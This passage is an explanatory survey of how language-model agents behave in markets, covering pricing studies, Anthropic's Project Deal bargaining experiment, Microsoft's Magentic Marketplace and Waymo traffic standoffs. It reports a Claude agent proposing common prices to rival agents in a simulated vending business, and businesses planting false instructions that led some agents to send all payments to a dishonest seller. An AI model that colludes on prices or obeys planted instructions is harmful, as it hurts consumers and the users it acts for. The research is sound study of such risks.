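Prices also depend on how the seller sets up its agent. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. Agents that chose a price every round after seeing the full record of past prices kept prices high. Agents that saw only summaries, and every 25 rounds chose a range of prices and the probability of charging each, moved towards the competitive price when they played each other. In some mixed pairs, one agent set a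 high price and the other learned to charge slightly less and take the customers. The first sometimes cut its price briefly to win some customers back. Prices could stay above cost even though the sellers never settled on a fixed price. A regulator who examined only the model and its prompt could therefore miss the cause of high prices.

Agents that can send messages may collude openly. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a February 2026 report by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, on a simulated vending business. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents and later noted that its "pricing coordination worked". Agents can also avoid competing by dividing up the products, as in a quantity game in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024).

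All these LLM results come from simulations. Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and the Chinese resale platform Xianyu have recently adopted generative AI for pricing, but Keppo and colleagues say such uses are too new to have produced much public data. Fish and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Adams, Fang, Liu and Wang, which found that markups grew faster at firms that had adopted AI pricing. Firms choose whether to adopt it, so the software may not have caused all of that difference.

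### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a one-week experiment in December 2025 in which Claude agents bought and sold belongings on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees. Each employee had a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The agents then posted offers and bargained on Slack, an office messaging service, without consulting the employees.

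Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting an agent that ran on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Employees exchanged goods based on only one of the markets, an all-Opus one, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

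Each sale resembles Battle of the Sexes, because both sides want a deal but prefer different prices. In the experiment, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Suppose the seller would have accepted as little as $30 and the buyer would have paid up to $80. Any price in between would give them a joint gain of $50, but the seller would get $35 of it at the higher price and $8 at the lower one, with the rest going to the buyer.

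The stronger model got better results for its users on most measures:

- Users with Opus completed about two more deals than users with Haiku.
- For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer.
- Items offered by Opus were about 7 percentage points more likely to sell, but this difference was not statistically significant.

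Together, the two price effects mean an item would cost about $5.13 more when Opus sold it to Haiku than when Haiku sold it to Opus, a large difference in a market where the median price was $12. The estimate is less certain than the random assignment suggests, because the agents chose which deals to make and Opus may have found better opportunities.

Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect. Sellers who gave this instruction got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews.

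The employees didn't seem to notice which model they had. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated the fairness of deals 4.05 on average for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. This is weak evidence that people can't tell the difference, because with so few people even a split of 19 to 9 would not have been statistically significant. But a customer with only one agent would find it harder to spot a disadvantage than these employees, who could compare their results from all four markets.

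### Unequal ability and unequal payoffs

The employees in Project Deal had unequal agents, but a given deal was worth the same to them whichever agent they had. The bike's owner, for example, would have valued $65 just as much with Haiku as with Opus. Giving both sides the same model would remove the inequality between the agents.

Payoffs would remain unequal even if the agents were identical. Suppose a buyer needs a bike by tomorrow and the seller can easily wait. The buyer loses more if the deal fails, so an equally skilled seller can still hold out for a higher price.

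Unequal agents and unequal bargaining positions also call for different remedies. A marketplace could give every user an equally capable agent, but it would need transfers or rules to protect a buyer in a weak position. Better agents can raise the joint payoff by finding deals that weaker ones miss. However, some of the additional deals that Opus completed may only have replaced deals that a Haiku user would otherwise have made.

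A completed deal doesn't prove that anyone gained, either. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

### A simulated marketplace

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) built a larger market where agents ordered meals or hired contractors for up to 100 artificial customers from up to 300 artificial businesses. Each customer needed certain items and features, such as a particular dish and outdoor seating. An order was worth twice the average price of the items if it met every requirement, and nothing otherwise.

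For example, if the items cost $11 on average, a suitable order is worth $22 to the customer. At a price of $11, the customer gains $11 and the restaurant takes in $11. If the customer needs outdoor seating and the restaurant has none, the restaurant still takes in $11 but the customer loses $11. A mismatch therefore hurts only the customer, whereas in the coordination games it hurts both agents.

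Agents running GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers when a search tool supplied the three best matches. Raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced the customers' total gain by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning effort, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

All the models also favoured the first offer they received, choosing it 60 to 100% of the time, and almost never chose the third. This helped businesses that responded quickly and hurt customers and slower businesses with better offers. It could create a social dilemma among the businesses, because each would have a reason to pay for faster responses, but none would gain an advantage if all did so.

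Differences in ability also mattered when some businesses put false instructions to the customers' agents in their own descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted these and every other trick in the test, but agents running GPT-4o and two small open-weight models often sent all their payments to the dishonest business.

### Standoffs between self-driving cars

Two self-driving cars that meet at a narrow spot have to break a tie over which one goes first. Hayler and colleagues included a narrow-tunnel task in their tests for this reason, and they cite a July 2024 video of two driverless Waymo taxis failing to coordinate.

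Miami New Times' *Waymo standoff blocks Miami Beach intersection* describes a similar case, based on a 21-second video. Two Waymo cars sat motionless at an intersection while traffic built up behind one of them. The other drivers' wait ended when one of the Waymos turned right. The company probably cared little which car went first, so the two cars' payoffs were close to equal. The delay mainly affected the passengers and the people behind them.

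The video is consistent with a failed tie-break, but it doesn't show why the cars stopped or why one finally moved. That car may have moved because of a delay built into the software, a change in the traffic or help from a remote operator. If the cause was a tie, Waymo could fix it within its own fleet by letting the lower-numbered car go first, as long as the cars could identify each other. Cars from different companies would need a common rule.

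Another reported standoff looks less like a coordination failure, because Waymo may want its cars to stop after a collision. According to Jalopnik's *Waymo Three Way Is Not As Thrilling At It Sounds*, two Waymo cars froze after hitting each other on a dead-end street in San Francisco, and a third stopped to wait for the path to clear. The street stayed blocked until a Waymo employee arrived. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* mentions a passenger who reported being stuck behind a cluster of Waymos for 50 minutes, but gives no cause.

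### The limits of field evidence

Researchers set the payoffs in a laboratory game but usually have to infer them in the field. A high petrol price may reflect collusion, higher costs or strong demand. Project Deal's interviews recorded what people said they would pay or accept, which may differ from what the goods were worth to them. Outsiders don't know how the cars' software weighs a delay against the risk of a crash. Without the payoffs, it is hard to tell whether agents failed to coordinate, acted in their own interest or did what their owners wanted.

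Comparison groups are also rare. Project Deal had one because Anthropic assigned the models at random, but its participants were volunteers from a single company, trading with colleagues. Assad and colleagues could compare petrol stations that appeared to use algorithms with others that didn't. No such comparison exists for the standoffs. People film cars that block a road, not the many that pass each other without trouble, so we can't estimate from the videos how often coordination fails.

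Much of the evidence comes from companies with a stake in the results. Anthropic designed Project Deal, supplied all the agents and recruited its own staff. Waymo has the records that could explain the Miami Beach standoff, but did not immediately respond to the newspaper's questions. Outsiders can usually study only what a company chooses to release or what happens in public, though investigators sometimes see more. For example, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that many agents in an evaluation had organised themselves through a shared message board.
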